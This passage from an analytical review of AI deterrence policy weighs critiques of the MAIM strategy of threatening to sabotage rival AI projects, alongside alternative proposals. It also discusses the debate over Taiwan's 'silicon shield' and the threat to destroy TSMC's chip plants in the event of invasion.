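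The race itself is dangerous, but this doesn't show that open threats would make it safer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) could not determine whether racing or open threats carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both if states threaten each other with sabotage and if the US government races for superintelligence, and as low under an agreed halt.

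Developers could also protect their data centres or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and could push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They want governments to agree not to build such defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

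The objection that AI development will disperse is harder to answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms, better chips and training across several sites will eventually let developers match today's most advanced AI without huge data centres. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while but not stop it. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's work. That balance would be hard to maintain deliberately.

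Critics also doubt that anyone could say when an attack was justified. AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a threshold at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. MIRI considers this threshold too late to leave a margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

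They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney offers a rough estimate of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay US AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that MAIM's success depends on several uncertain conditions.

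Some critics of MAIM want to make AI infrastructure easier to repair or replace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Spare data centres and shorter recovery times would strengthen this strategy but weaken MAIM, which depends on lasting damage.

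*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead looks for ways to convince other countries that the United States would not use superior AI to trample them. The United States has yet to settle on an approach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, says that a national AI deterrence strategy would fill a "significant gap". It suggests responding to attacks on American AI with measures such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

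### Taiwan's silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is much older than MAIM. A newspaper article in 2000 argued that Taiwan had a "silicon shield" because the United States would defend the island's chip industry as it had defended Kuwait's oil. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) points out that by 2021 China needed Taiwan's chips too.

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan use this dependence as a deterrent by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. China would then gain the island without its most valuable industry. They cited Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and McKinney and Harris expected the economic damage to last for years after the war. The three to seven years needed to replace Taiwan's output support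 that expectation.

The damage would last long enough to deter China, so the main doubt is whether Taiwan would carry out the threat. McKinney and Harris themselves call credibility the challenge. Taiwan would have to wreck its most important industry after the threat had already failed to prevent an invasion. Yadav and Reason think this could damage Taiwanese morale, give China a propaganda victory and leave the United States with less reason to help. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's forces would need advanced chips for their missiles, and favors a chip embargo against China instead.

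American officials have also had an economic reason to object. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, estimated that losing the fabs would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that the threat deters only if China is sure it could never use the fabs.

Other critics consider destruction unnecessary, because the fabs could not keep running without ASML's parts and service. McKinney doubts this would hold forever, since Chinese engineers have already found ways to get more out of older lithography machines. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines after an invasion. McKinney thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible, but calls the gain in deterrence marginal.

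China's claim to Taiwan is mainly political and predates the chip industry, so chips could only be one consideration among several. Export controls are making them a weaker one, because they reduce China's peacetime access to Taiwan's best chips and therefore how much it would lose in a war.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that Taiwan's "silicon shield" could become a target. American AI companies depend on Taiwan far more than Chinese ones do, so a Chinese government that feared falling too far behind in AI to catch up might see an advantage in cutting off the supply of chips. Based on 2026 figures, losing Taiwan's 90% share of AI chip output would raise Huawei's share of the world's new AI computing power from under 4% to more than a third. The incentive would be strongest in the next few years, before new plants in Arizona reduce American dependence on Taiwan.

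But a larger share of new chips would not soon give China more computing power than the United States. American companies would keep the chips they already had, which far exceed what Huawei makes in a year. China would also suffer from the loss of Taiwan's ordinary chips and from any sanctions or war that followed.
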